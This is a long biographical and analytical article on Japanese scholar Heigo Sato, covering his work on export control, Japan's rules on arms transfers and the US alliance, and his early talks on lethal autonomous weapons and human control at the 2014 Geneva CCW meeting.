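# Heigo Sato, Japanese scholar of arms control, export control and autonomous weapons

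## Sato's career and fields of study

Heigo Sato (佐藤丙午) is a Japanese scholar of international relations and a professor at Takushoku University, a private university in Tokyo. He mainly studies arms control, export control and US security policy. Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding, deploying or using weapons. Export control is a state's licensing of sales and transfers of weapons, and of goods or know-how with military uses. Japanese officials call it security trade control (安全保障貿易管理).

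A smaller part of Sato's work concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, though states still dispute the exact definition. The grants database of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists a 2019 article by Sato on "killer robots", innovation and ethics in the journal *Gaikō* (外交, "Diplomacy"), and a chapter on LAWS that he wrote with two co-authors for a 2025 introduction to disarmament.

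Sato also spoke on the subject at a conference in Kyoto in March 2019. His outline for the talk, *人工知能の安全保障上の可能性と情報の管理について* (2019) ("The security potential of artificial intelligence and the control of information"), has a block of headings on the Geneva talks held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. States have discussed LAWS there since 2014, and since 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). One of Sato's headings is human control, the human judgement and supervision that must remain over a weapon's use of force. How much must remain, and at what stage, is disputed. Beneath that heading Sato wrote "definition of control" but gave no definition, as is typical of lecture outlines.

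### Hitotsubashi and the defence ministry's institute

Sato comes from Okayama Prefecture in western Japan. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's English profile, he received a PhD in political science from Hitotsubashi University in 1999. The National Diet Library lists the degree as a doctorate of law (博士(法学)). These need not conflict, since Japanese universities often teach politics in law faculties, but the library's catalogue is probably the better guide to the formal title.

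Sato's doctoral thesis, *アメリカの武器移転政策(1969-1994)* (1999), examines American policy on arms transfers, meaning the sale or gift of weapons to other states, from 1969 to 1994. Its subtitle names two influences on the policy, the international system and the political process, and its first part sets out a theoretical framework covering both arms exports and export control. So Sato was already treating the sale of weapons and the control of those sales as one subject, and he continued to write on arms transfers afterwards.

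Sato's first known employer was the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS, 防衛研究所), where he was a research assistant and then a senior fellow. NIDS is the think tank of Japan's Ministry of Defense, which was still the Defense Agency when Sato worked there and became a ministry in 2007. By its own account, NIDS is the country's only national institute for research and teaching on security. Its about 90 researchers study security policy, international affairs and military history, and it also runs courses for senior officers of the Self-Defense Forces and officials from other ministries. Arms control is one of the specialities on its staff list of August 2026.

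The profiles do not give the year Sato started at NIDS. He was still a senior fellow (主任研究官) there on 3 September 2005, according to the outline of a talk he gave that day on US security policy and export control, *アメリカの安全保障政策と輸出管理* (2005). He moved to Takushoku the following year.

### Takushoku University

Sato was a professor at Takushoku University by September 2012 at the latest, although the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which says he joined the university in 2006, lists him as a professor "since 2014". The undated outline of his talk on American export control reform, *米国の輸出管理改革*, gives his title as professor (教授) at the university's Institute of World Studies. He gave the talk at the twelfth conference of the Japan Association of International Security and Trade, a learned society for export control. That conference fell between the society's eleventh, held on 25 September 2010 according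 to its activity report for that year, *２０１０年度活動報告*, and its fourteenth, held on 15 September 2012 according to the agenda of its ninth general meeting, *第9回総会 議案* (2013).

The change in 2014 may have been to Sato's position in the Faculty of International Studies, the university's teaching faculty for the subject. The byline of his *From the "Three Principles of Arms Exports"* (2014), an essay on Japan's new rules for arms transfers, lists him as professor in both the faculty and the institute in May of that year. This is a guess from bylines, and the Sasakawa profile contains no explanation.

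The Institute of World Studies (海外事情研究所, literally "research institute for overseas affairs") is attached to the university. Its English name varies, and the NII record of another Takushoku professor also lists it as the "Institute of Foreign Affairs". Descriptions of its work are thin. Wikiwand's *Takushoku University*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists Takushoku among the few Japanese universities with an institute for geopolitics in international relations and security. This is presumably the institute it means, though the article is a weak and somewhat promotional source. Sato has also been the institute's vice-director. He has published in *Kaigai jijō* (海外事情), the journal that shares its name, including a 2019 article on how export control was changing.

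The NII database lists only the Faculty of International Studies as his affiliation for 2017 to 2026, but its entries come from grant paperwork and do not rule out a second post. His work there has included examining doctorates. In January 2020 he was chief examiner of a thesis on American economic sanctions against the spread of nuclear weapons, submitted for a doctorate in security (博士(安全保障)), according to the examiners' report, *松本栄子氏課程博士審査報告書* (Sato, Kawakami and colleagues, 2020). Takashi Kawakami, another of the examiners, was then director of the Institute of World Studies.

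The same database lists six research projects, two of them led by Sato. The first of these, from 2017 to 2019, was on how scientific and technological innovation affects international security, and it led to the "killer robots" article. The second, on data governance, began in 2026. Sato worked on the other four under colleagues at Hitotsubashi, Doshisha and Nagasaki universities. One was on emerging technologies and international order, one on export control and economic security, and two on nuclear arms. The chapter on LAWS is part of the later nuclear project, which examined how to restructure arms control for new technologies.

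Sato also co-edited a book on nuclear disarmament in 2024 with Fumihiko Yoshida, Seiji Endo and Akira Mayama. NII gives its title as designing a nuclear-free "world" (世界), but the Hiroshima Peace Institute's *Prof. Sato contributes a book review* (2026) has "era" (時代) instead. A different Professor Sato wrote that review.

### The export control society and the ministry

The learned society that organized several of these talks, JAIST (日本安全保障貿易学会), shares its initials with a much better-known science university, the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. It was founded at Waseda University on 31 May 2005. A week later, its first president, Takehiko Yamamoto, explained its purpose in *日本安全保障貿易学会の発足* (2005). He wrote that scholars, officials and companies in the United States had formed an "export control community" whose findings fed into law and firms' own procedures, and that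 Japan should have one too. The society's rules accordingly open membership to people from industry, government and universities.

Sato had been involved since the society's first conference, where he gave the talk of September 2005. He succeeded Setsuko Aoki of Keio University as president for the term that began in September 2013. The officers for that term came from universities, business and government, according to JAIST's *第５期（2013年９月～）役員* (2014). Aoki stayed on as one vice-president, and the other came from the trading house Mitsui. Toshiba had a seat on the board, and two economy ministry officials were members ex officio. Sato was vice-president under Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo in the term that began in September 2019, according to JAIST's *第８期（2019年９月15～）役員* (2020).

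He has also advised the government directly, as a member of the subcommittee on security trade control at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which issues Japan's export licences. Two undated membership lists include him. The earlier one, *安全保障貿易管理小委員会 委員名簿*, has 17 people, among them university presidents, a lawyer, a journalist and the astronaut Naoko Yamazaki. The later one, *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会 委員等名簿*, has 12 members, with Aoki as chair and observers from the main business federations. His membership is little evidence of what he advised, but it does mean that he knew export control as a working system of licences and company compliance, as well as a topic for articles.

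### Licences and treaties

Sato has worked in both export control and arms control, two distinct fields concerned with limiting weapons.

Arms control is easy to confuse with disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons. The Soviet-American agreements of the 1970s that capped missile launchers were arms control, while the convention that obliges its members to destroy their chemical weapons is disarmament. Usage has changed over time. The legal scholar Mitsuru Kurosawa, in *軍縮国際法* (2007), associates the early United Nations with plans for complete disarmament, the Cold War with arms control, and the post-Cold War years with disarmament and non-proliferation. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop weapons from spreading. Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to new holders, from vertical proliferation, its increase or improvement among those who already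 have it.

Suppose a Japanese firm makes an infrared camera sensor, and a parcel company abroad wants to buy it so that delivery drones can land in the dark. The same sensor would help an armed drone find a person at night. The sensor is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and its design doesn't determine how it will be used.

Export control deals with this at the point of sale. The firm checks whether the sensor is on the government's control list and, if it is, applies for a licence. Officials then look at the buyer as much as the product. In an outline of American rules, *米国の再輸出規制と国際交渉*, Sato listed the factors that can affect a decision: the item's classification, the destination, the end user, the end use and the conduct of those involved. Washington can also require a licence when someone ships a foreign product on to a third country, if the product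 contains more than a set share of American goods. Sato asked whether a government can control the end user at all once the product has gone. For military goods, the State Department tries to do so with checks before the licence and after delivery. Sato counted 80 department officials, eight military personnel and 45 contractors on that work in 2006.

A treaty would restrict the weapon itself. States might agree not to build, or not to use, a drone that picks out and attacks people on its own. The parcel company could still buy as many sensors as it liked on the open market. States that joined would accept a limit on their own forces. Export control imposes no such limit, since a government can block every export of the sensor and still fit it to its own drones. Licensing therefore works mainly against horizontal proliferation. However, a government can start licensing immediately, without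 other states' agreement, while a treaty does not bind states that stay out.

If one state restricts exports of a sensor and firms in five other countries make a similar one, the buyer can go to one of them. Supplier states have therefore formed control regimes, in which they coordinate their export controls on a class of goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, matters most for a sensor. Its members agree on common lists, but each decides on its own licences.

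Sato's outline of September 2005 has a grid that sorts American policy by whether a technology is essentially military or is commercial with significant military applications, and by whether it is mainly American or available on a world market. Under the grid, if a commercial technology is mainly American, the United States should monitor it, license it and restrict its transfer. Where there is a world market, the United States should lead international restrictions. In both cases it should also work on its own technological edge. The outline does not make clear whether the grid is Sato's own proposal or a summary of American thinking, so it is safer to read it as a description of the problem.

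The border between military and dual-use goods is partly a political choice too. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and the State Department licenses munitions. Commercial communications satellites have been in both categories, and Egashira (江頭, 2025) traces their treatment across administrations in *宇宙関連技術・物品に関する米国輸出管理規制の検討*. The first Bush administration changed which department was in charge of them, and the Clinton administration loosened the rules further. The controls tightened after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported on technology transfers to China, and the Commerce Department relaxed them again in 2014.

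## Arms transfers, export control and the US alliance

Japan is an odd country in which to study arms transfers, because for nearly half a century it sold almost no weapons abroad.

### The old ban and the Three Principles

Heigo Sato wrote *Japan's Arms Export and Defense Production Policy* (2015) as a visiting scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The paper describes how Japan came to restrict its arms exports. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato said that Japan would not export arms to communist countries, countries under a UN arms embargo or countries involved in international conflicts. In 1976 Prime Minister Takeo Miki called for "restraint" (*tsutsushimu*) in exports to all other countries too. The two statements arose from small incidents, in which the University of Tokyo exported "pencil rockets" to Indonesia and Yugoslavia and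 a company called Hotta Hagane sent a half-finished gun tube to South Korea.

Sato calls the total ban a "myth". The principles were only guidance on how to apply the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Law. But the meaning of "restraint" was unclear, and by Sato's account the ruling Liberal Democratic Party strictly controlled exports because it feared looking anti-pacifist in its contest with the Socialists.

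Later governments made 21 exemptions to the ban from 1983 onwards. The first let Japan pass military technology to the United States. Others covered a missile interceptor the two countries were developing together, equipment Japanese troops took on peacekeeping missions, and machinery for destroying landmines. In 2011 the Noda government gave general approval to joint development with foreign partners, on certain conditions.

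On 1 April 2014, Shinzo Abe's government replaced the old rules with the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published the official English text under the same title (2014).

The first principle prohibits transfers that would break a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution, and transfers to any "country party to a conflict". That phrase now means a country against which the Security Council is taking measures after an armed attack. Opposition parties had used the vaguer old wording to argue that the United States was involved in conflicts and should receive no transfers. Sato welcomed the end of what he called a "futile debate". But the new definition is very narrow. The Council's permanent members can veto measures against themselves, so the clause would hardly ever stop a sale to one of them.

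The second principle limits all other transfers to those that support peace and international cooperation or Japan's security. Joint development with the United States and other partners qualifies, as does support for Japan's Self-Defense Forces. Officials must examine the destination, the end user and the risk to Japan, and the National Security Council handles the most sensitive cases. In practice, Japan could export its own finished products only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping.

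Under the third principle, a recipient government must normally get Japan's consent before it puts the equipment to another use or passes it on. One exception covers international systems for sharing parts. Sato gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose shared supply chain could take Japanese parts to Israel, which had no formal defence relationship with Japan.

The 21 exemptions survive, mostly as general categories within the second principle. Peacekeeping equipment comes under peace and international cooperation, and the interceptor under joint development. A new project of a familiar kind no longer needs its own exemption. This may be why Sato could write in the same paper that the new guidelines "do not significantly alter existing measures" and that they were "historic". Much of what they permitted was already possible, but the ordinary rules now allowed it.

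### New rules and little experience

Sato assessed the change six weeks later in the essay *From the "Three Principles of Arms Exports"*, published in a commentary series run jointly by several Japanese institutes and on the Nakasone Peace Institute's website. He expected exports to grow in both quantity and kind, but not quickly. He considered the rules conservative by American and European standards. He thought exports were unlikely to let Japanese firms produce in bulk and cut unit costs, as some analysts hoped, because the firms were far behind their American and European competitors.

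Sato mainly argued that being allowed to export arms is different from knowing how to do it. Government and industry were entering "uncharted waters" without enough experience, and the rules did not define which countries counted as security partners. He also noted that Japan's early contacts with Australia, the Philippines and India might form an unplanned regional grouping. He regarded a balance of power as a result of arms trade, "not a manageable policy goal", and left open whether Japan should welcome the grouping or resist it.

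In the 2015 paper, Sato questioned whether the economy ministry, which had the legal power to license weapons, could judge which ones to approve. The defence ministry knew weapons but lacked the know-how for export control. Japan had long practice in checking the end users of dual-use goods but, in his words, "no credible expertise on defense trade". In his interviews, industry leaders were reluctant to look for business without the government, while officials complained that industry was passive. He proposed a permanent council, preferably in the Prime Minister's Office, with members from business and universities, to decide on arms sales and guide the ministries.

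Later events mostly fit his caution. Before the rules changed again in 2026, Japan's exports included flak jackets, gas masks and civilian vehicles for Ukraine and a radar for the Philippines, according to the Associated Press (2026). This record alone doesn't show whether inexperience or tight rules kept exports modest. But in November 2026 a former head of Japan's defence equipment agency still thought new rules would not be enough. In an interview with the business magazine *Tōyō Keizai*, *迎撃ミサイルも小銃と同じ｢武器｣区分* (2026), he put a central command for exports first among the practical steps still needed, an idea close to Sato's council.

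### What the rules mean for the alliance

In *防衛装備移転三原則と日米安全保障関係* ("The Three Principles on defence equipment transfer and US-Japan security relations"), an undated paper he wrote for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation after October 2015, Sato argues that Japan's old ban on arms exports had suited the United States in some ways. Japan had rebuilt its arms industry largely on American production licences, and because it exported so little, that technology was unlikely to reach third countries. The United States also did not have to treat Japan as a competitor in military technology.

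Under the new rules, Japan could now choose partners according to its own interests, so the allies would need to coordinate who supplied what. Sato suggests starting with equipment that Japan still makes under licence but the United States no longer produces. Japan would gain standing as a co-developer, but it would also share the blame if a partner misused the equipment or passed it on. He warns that correct paperwork may not be enough and that Japan may need its own intelligence on where its equipment goes.

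He also expected Japanese companies to need the American market. Many of the materials and basic technologies for future weapons are still ordinary dual-use goods, and he thought the government could not know in advance which would succeed. They would have to compete to survive, and Japan's defence budget was too small to support that competition at home. His fourth area is non-proliferation. A country that might actually export weapons has more at stake in international talks on controlling them, and Sato concluded that Japan now needed to take part in the talks on satellites, cyber technology and LAWS.

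Sato acknowledges that the partnership is unequal. Japan needs American technology far more often than the United States needs Japanese technology, and Japan is only one of several suppliers to the American military. Even the products that Japan was then promoting abroad depended on the United States. The Sōryū-class submarine had an American combat system, and the US-2 seaplane contained American licensed systems. Sato advises Japan to join American projects at the design stage, so that its components become hard to replace.

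This was a big change for companies used to building American designs under licence. In the 2015 paper, Sato reports that Japanese manufacturers reacted negatively when asked to join the programme that produced the F-35, then asked when they could have a licence to build the F-22, an older American fighter. He bases this on one interview, but it illustrates the reliance on licensed production that he wanted them to give up. His account of the US government's reasoning is harder to check because he cites no American officials or documents for it.

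### The rules since 2014, and the case against them

The government amended the principles in December 2023 and again on 21 April 2026. By early 2026 Japan could return weapons made under licence to the country that owned the licence, and could sell the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy to some other countries. The April revision removed the five categories, so Japan may in principle export any finished product, including fighters and submarines, according to the Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026). Japan may send lethal equipment only to countries that have signed a transfer agreement with it, 17 at the time, and normally not to a country where fighting is under way. The government must promptly notify parliament once it decides to permit such a transfer.

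In the government's questions and answers on the revision, *防衛装備移転三原則及び運用指針の改正について* (2026), officials explained the change partly by saying that firms and partner countries held back because it could be hard to tell whether a product fitted one of the five categories. Sato had noticed the same hesitation in 2015, but he attributed part of it to public hostility to the arms trade, which new categories cannot remove.

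More changes may follow. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the *Asahi Shimbun*, reported in November that the government might drop the reference in the document's preamble to Japan's policy of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. The government also planned to add provisions on research and development premised on exports. In his paper on the alliance, Sato saw no possibility of Japanese firms making equipment solely for export under the rules then in force.

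Opponents argue that the April change violates Japan's pacifist constitution and will raise tensions abroad. In *高市政府声称出口武器能推动经济增长，日本专家驳斥* (2026), Shinichi Shirato, an emeritus professor at Meiji University, told Phoenix Television that other states would respond to Japan's military build-up by strengthening their own forces, which could start an arms race.

Sato replies most directly to a slightly different charge, that arms makers are "merchants of death" who prolong wars for profit. In 2015 he wrote that the Japanese public seemed to conflate this charge with worries about the wartime economy and the military-industrial complex, and that government and industry should spend years explaining why the country needs a defence industry. This advice about persuasion doesn't answer Shirato. Sato comes closer in his paper on the alliance, where he presents Japan's exports as restrained and says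 that the country should give away used equipment only where this would not upset the regional military balance. But this reply relied on the limits of 2014, and it is weaker now that Japan may export missiles and destroyers.

On economic growth, Sato is closer to the critics. Shirato doubts that defence investment is large enough to lift the whole economy. Sato's *防衛産業による経済成長策に関わる課題* ("Problems with using the defence industry for economic growth"), published in the July 2026 issue of *CISTEC Journal*, describes four routes to growth: government spending, foreign sales by defence firms, civilian uses of military technology, and military uses of civilian technology. The internet and satellite navigation are the usual examples of military technology put to civilian use, but Sato points out that they grew out of military needs and that many other technologies never reached the market. He concludes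 that the direct economic benefit of investing in military technology is smaller than people expect. He does not reject growth as an aim, but he wants the government to show how defence policy would lead to it.

### Export control as pressure

A government can also use export control to put pressure on another state. Sato's 2019 article on changes in export control, *輸出管理の変容*, appeared when this was becoming a major issue. That November, Shin Hosaka, a senior trade ministry official, said in *アジアの地域統合とグローバルエコノミー* (2019) that the United States had put a broad range of emerging technologies under export control as part of its rivalry with China. NII lists Sato's article without an abstract, and Hosaka's talk gives context for the article but doesn't show what Sato argued.

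On 1 July 2019, Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and resist, three materials used to make semiconductors. On 28 August it also removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations. Exporters could no longer use general bulk licences for the country, and they needed a licence even for unlisted goods that might help someone develop weapons. The Japanese government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. President Moon Jae-in called the measures economic retaliation, and his government decided to end its military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, as Tomoyoshi Nakajima recounts in *日本の対韓国輸出管理強化*.

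Sato spoke about the dispute on 15 September. His outline, *政策手段としての安全保障貿易管理* (2019) ("Security trade control as a policy instrument"), opens with the question of whether the ministry had acted from practical concern or political calculation, but records no answer. He listed Japan's aims as expressing distrust of South Korea's conduct, getting Seoul to tighten its controls and promoting talks between officials. He also listed, in brackets, retaliation linked to the dispute over Koreans forced to work for Japan in wartime. He may have used brackets because he doubted this motive, or only because Tokyo denied it.

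In the outline, Sato distinguished several purposes of economic pressure, including holding an alliance together, changing another state's policy, punishing it, sending it a message and satisfying voters at home. He noted that such measures are hard to interpret because governments have several aims at once and the aims shift as the other side reacts. To judge a measure, he proposed asking whether it could plausibly produce the desired change, how badly the target needs the goods and whether it can buy them elsewhere. He added that pressure can fail because it stirs up nationalism in a democracy or because the target gets used to it.

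Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang later measured the controls' effects on trade in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2023). They found that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, but found no effect on exports of the other two materials. South Korea may have shifted some of its purchases to suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. By Sato's test of alternative supply, the controls put only weak pressure on South Korea, although they could still have worked if they were meant only as a signal.

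People still disagree about the motive. CISTEC, the export control centre that publishes the journal, called the retaliation theory a misunderstanding in its 2023 comment on the draft order to restore South Korea to the list. CISTEC works closely with the ministry and exporters, so it is not neutral. According to a project summary in the KAKENHI grants database, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman treated the measures in 2019 as a case of turning trade into a weapon. Calling the measures export control would not have settled the legal question. At the same conference as Sato, the trade lawyer Tsuyoshi Kawase explained in *対韓国輸出管理強化とWTO協定* (2019) that a World Trade Organization panel must examine a security defence and can apply only the organization's own agreements, not the rules of a control regime such as Wassenaar.

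"Economic statecraft", the term Sato used throughout the outline, is also the title of a 1985 book by the American political scientist David Baldwin. Baldwin argued that one should judge economic pressure against the alternatives, including war, instead of asking only whether it makes the target give in. Sato made a similar point in 2019, noting that a government may choose economic measures of uncertain effect to avoid using force. In 2023 he supervised the Japanese translation of Baldwin's book. His work on the translation shows that his interest in the subject outlasted the Korean dispute, though not that he accepts Baldwin's conclusions.

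### Nuclear disarmament

Waseda University Press published the 368-page book on nuclear disarmament that Sato co-edited in 2024. NII credits all four editors as contributors but gives no breakdown by chapter, so readers cannot tell from the record which proposals are Sato's. From 2021 to 2023 he also belonged to a project, led by his co-editor Yoshida, on whether nuclear disarmament is compatible with security. The question is difficult for Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection.

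## How Sato came to autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2015

Sato gave his first known talk on autonomous weapons to JAIST, the export control society, on 22 March 2014, ten days before Japan replaced its rules on arms exports. His outline is titled *無人自動兵器の拡散と戦争の変化* (2014) ("The spread of unmanned autonomous weapons and changes in war"). That May he spoke in Geneva at the first meeting of states on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and in September 2015 he returned to the subject at JAIST.

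Autonomous weapons were already on the diplomatic agenda by March 2014. The members of the CCW had agreed in November 2013 to hold the Geneva meeting, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), written by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. People were discussing the subject in Japan too. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), raised his concerns with a director at Japan's Foreign Ministry in late 2013, according to Stanford CIS's *Growing chorus of experts is raising ethical questions about the future*.

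Other Japanese scholars approached these weapons through the law of war. In *致死性自律型ロボット (LARs) の国際法規制をめぐる新動向* (January 2014), Seigo Iwamoto (岩本誠吾) reviewed the reports of UN investigators and Human Rights Watch, then examined whether such weapons would be lawful under international humanitarian law. Sato mentioned neither those reports nor the CCW in his outline. The main document he used was the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems from 2011 to 2036, and he closed by asking what role export control should have.

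Another of his headings, "mass production and 'special design'", concerns manufacture and export. He was probably thinking of export control lists, which often cover a part only if it was "specially designed" for a military product. A mass-produced part can fall outside these controls even when it works just as well in a weapon.

This evidence suggests that Sato came to autonomous weapons through the spread of military technology, but it is fairly weak. The organizers in Geneva may already have invited him by March, and anyone addressing an export control society would probably talk about export control. Sato does not say in either outline why he became interested in autonomous weapons, and no statement of his motives is known.

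Sato was still working on non-proliferation at the time. In slides from February 2014 or later, he reviewed how Asian and Pacific countries were carrying out Security Council resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, partly through export controls. One problem he listed was a lack of trained people in legislatures, administrations and universities.

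### Human judgement and responsibility

In March 2014, Sato gave two examples: the Samsung Techwin SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot from 2006, and Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. He used them to ask whether a system built into the front-line weapon should make the decision to attack. He then asked "how far" to include human judgement in the loop, the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, and called this an interface problem.

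*International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* (Akimoto 2019) sets out Human Rights Watch's three categories of human control over weapons. If a sentry gun at a border has a human in the loop, it can pick out an intruder but fires only when a soldier orders it to. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless the soldier watching it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the decision. Sato's question about "how far" has more possible answers than these three, since a soldier who has two seconds to stop the gun is technically on the loop but may not have time to judge whether it should fire.

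Sato also listed the reliability of AI, including its vulnerability to bugs, interference and jamming. If an enemy jams the radio link through which a soldier supervises a gun, the gun must either stop working or carry on without human control. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, raised a similar problem at the Geneva meeting, asking whether an unmanned vehicle that loses contact should go home, strike fixed targets or switch to surveillance. More speculatively, Sato asked whether to allow weapons that can reproduce themselves.

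Sato's only words on the law were "where legal responsibility lies". In Geneva, the German lawyer Thilo Marauhn argued that the decisive moment is the launch of the attack, so programmers, commanders and civilian supervisors would not escape the law. ICRAC objected that people would be handing later decisions to the machine. ICRAC member David Akerson added that software might increasingly write the weapon's code too (Acheson 2014, *Meaningful deliberation*). Marauhn's argument works better for a missile that hits its target minutes after launch than for a sentry gun that someone switched on three weeks before it fires.

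### Spread and destructiveness

The most developed part of the March outline is a scheme for choosing how to limit a weapon. Sato sorted weapons by how widely they have spread and how destructive they are.

Sato's choice of instrument depended on how widely a weapon had spread. He wrote "international treaties and codes of conduct" for widely held weapons and "control regimes" for those held by few. He did not give his reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. If only five countries make a weapon, they can agree to keep it from everyone else, but if fifty make it, a buyer will find a seller, so it makes more sense to limit what the holders do with it.

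The aim depends on how destructive the weapons are. For highly destructive weapons, the aim is to stop states that don't have them from catching up with those that do, which Sato equated with preventing horizontal proliferation. For less destructive weapons, the aim is transparency, which he connected with preventing vertical proliferation. Presumably states that can see each other's arsenals are less likely to build more weapons out of fear.

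Nuclear weapons are Sato's own example of high destructiveness. They are also concentrated, since only nine states have them, so the scheme assigns them control regimes aimed at maintaining the gap. This partly matches practice, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports of nuclear materials and technology. But the main barrier to new nuclear states is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined. The treaty also commits its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, which has no obvious place in a policy of maintaining the gap. Sato may have been describing how governments treat nuclear weapons without endorsing it.

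Sato placed unmanned weapons at the other end because he considered them widespread and, "at present", low in destructiveness. For such weapons, the response in his scheme is treaties or codes of conduct aimed at transparency. He concluded that states should aim to build international rules on development and deployment, which is one of the few clear recommendations in the outline.

Sato was addressing export control specialists, but under his scheme licensing was not the main way to control unmanned weapons. That may be why he ended by asking what role licensing should play. It could still keep particular parts from particular buyers.

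The recommendation covers unmanned weapons, which include drones with a human pilot on the ground. On a separate line, Sato wrote that automated weapons had not yet appeared and that the debate was about how to assess their potential. So he did not class LAWS as low in destructiveness.

That separate line points to a difficulty with the scheme that Sato did not develop. The scheme gives opposite answers depending on whether one counts finished weapons or their components. Nobody holds a weapon that does not exist, so a simple count of holders would make it as concentrated as possible, and the scheme would prescribe a control regime. But its components may be on sale everywhere. Kawaguchi (川口礼人), in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察*, a paper in the NIDS bulletin, notes that LAWS did not exist but that their components were dual-use technologies, so the risk of diversion was unavoidable. He wanted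 several layers of rules, involving governments, industry and research institutes.

The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is also a precedent for a treaty on a weapon that armies do not yet use. If states wait to negotiate until a weapon has spread, many armies could already depend on it.

Cheap weapons used in large numbers are another problem that Sato did not raise in March 2014. A small drone with a grenade is not very destructive, but a thousand of them might be. If destructiveness means the damage from a whole attack, these drones are both widespread and highly destructive, and the aim becomes maintaining a gap in weapons that people can build at home. Transparency would not help much either, since an armed group is unlikely to declare its drones.

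One way around this problem is to divide autonomous weapons into categories. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill et al., 2024) treats the spread of LAWS as inevitable but assesses its likelihood and impact across three categories: "minimum viable product" weapons, which include homemade ones, "military off the shelf" weapons and "boutique" weapons. Sato's two properties are more useful when applied to separate categories, because a regime might still work for a sophisticated system that only a few firms can make, even if it is hopeless for homemade drones.

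### The Geneva meeting of May 2014

The United Nations (2014) described the meeting of 13 to 16 May as the first step by states and international and non-governmental organizations to examine the implications of autonomous weapons, and reported record attendance. Sato attended with Japan's disarmament ambassador, Toshio Sano, and officials from the foreign, defence and economy ministries. Akimoto, citing Japan's delegation in Geneva, describes Sato as an expert on arms control and disarmament.

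He was also one of the 18 invited speakers. He spoke on 15 May in the session on military and operational questions, and the provisional agenda, CCW (2014), lists his talk as "Military implications of LAWS and possible ways to develop a risk management scheme". All four speakers in the session appeared in a personal capacity, so Sato was not stating Japan's position. Wareham also describes all four as having military experience, which in Sato's case probably means his years at NIDS.

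By her account, Sato told the meeting that LAWS would fundamentally change the nature of warfare and would lack a human sense of the situation on the battlefield. He thought that they might change how people understand international law and that states must pay attention to ethical standards when using force. He considered the precautionary principle relevant. It holds that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved that it will happen. He recommended "earnest discussion on the issue with great caution".

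This is a short paraphrase by a campaigner who wanted a ban, so it may give more weight to Sato's warnings than he did. It also omits the risk management scheme in his title, which may have been a version of the one from March, though the title alone is not enough to tell.

The other speakers disagreed about how much would change. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy thought, like Sato, that warfare was entering a new stage, and feared that human control would erode. He proposed limits on the number of machines, on devices smaller than a person and on machines that impersonate people. Unlike Sato's scheme from March, a limit on numbers would address the problem of cheap weapons used en masse. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, accepted that autonomous weapons were part of a military revolution but said they created no new capability. Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces doubted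 that armies would want them in populated areas, where soldiers need contact with people.

Japan presented its own position separately, in the opening debate. Its delegation was not convinced that anyone needed to develop LAWS and questioned whether they could comply with international humanitarian law. It wanted a common understanding of the definition, including the difference between autonomy and automation. It also asked states to recognize peaceful uses of autonomous technology, such as in the response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to Akimoto, Sano said that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons but would continue research on "non-lethal autonomous technology for defense purposes".

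Later in the week, Japan warned that fully autonomous weapons could make states more willing to use force, and called for safety measures to ensure that machines could not harm people without human control. After the session in which Sato spoke, the delegation said it was "not surprising" to hear "biased views" about LAWS. Wareham does not record whose views it meant.

Five states explicitly called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Japan was not among them. Many other states wanted to keep meaningful human control over attacks but had not agreed on what that meant. According to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), France and the United States thought it was too early even to define the weapons.

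Acheson notes in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that the chair's report listed four options: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research and a ban. Most of these fit Sato's March outline, since a ban would normally take a treaty, best practices resemble a code of conduct, and exchanging information is a form of transparency. The list did not include a control regime for suppliers, but India asked the meeting to consider the wider problem of proliferation, and ICRAC warned that the technology would spread quickly.

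### The talk of September 2015

When Sato spoke to JAIST again on 12 September 2015, he had added the Geneva talks to his material. *無人化技術* (2015) ("Unmanned technology"), his outline for that day, starts with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that July calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed it. Sato noted that Stephen Hawking's signature had attracted the international media.

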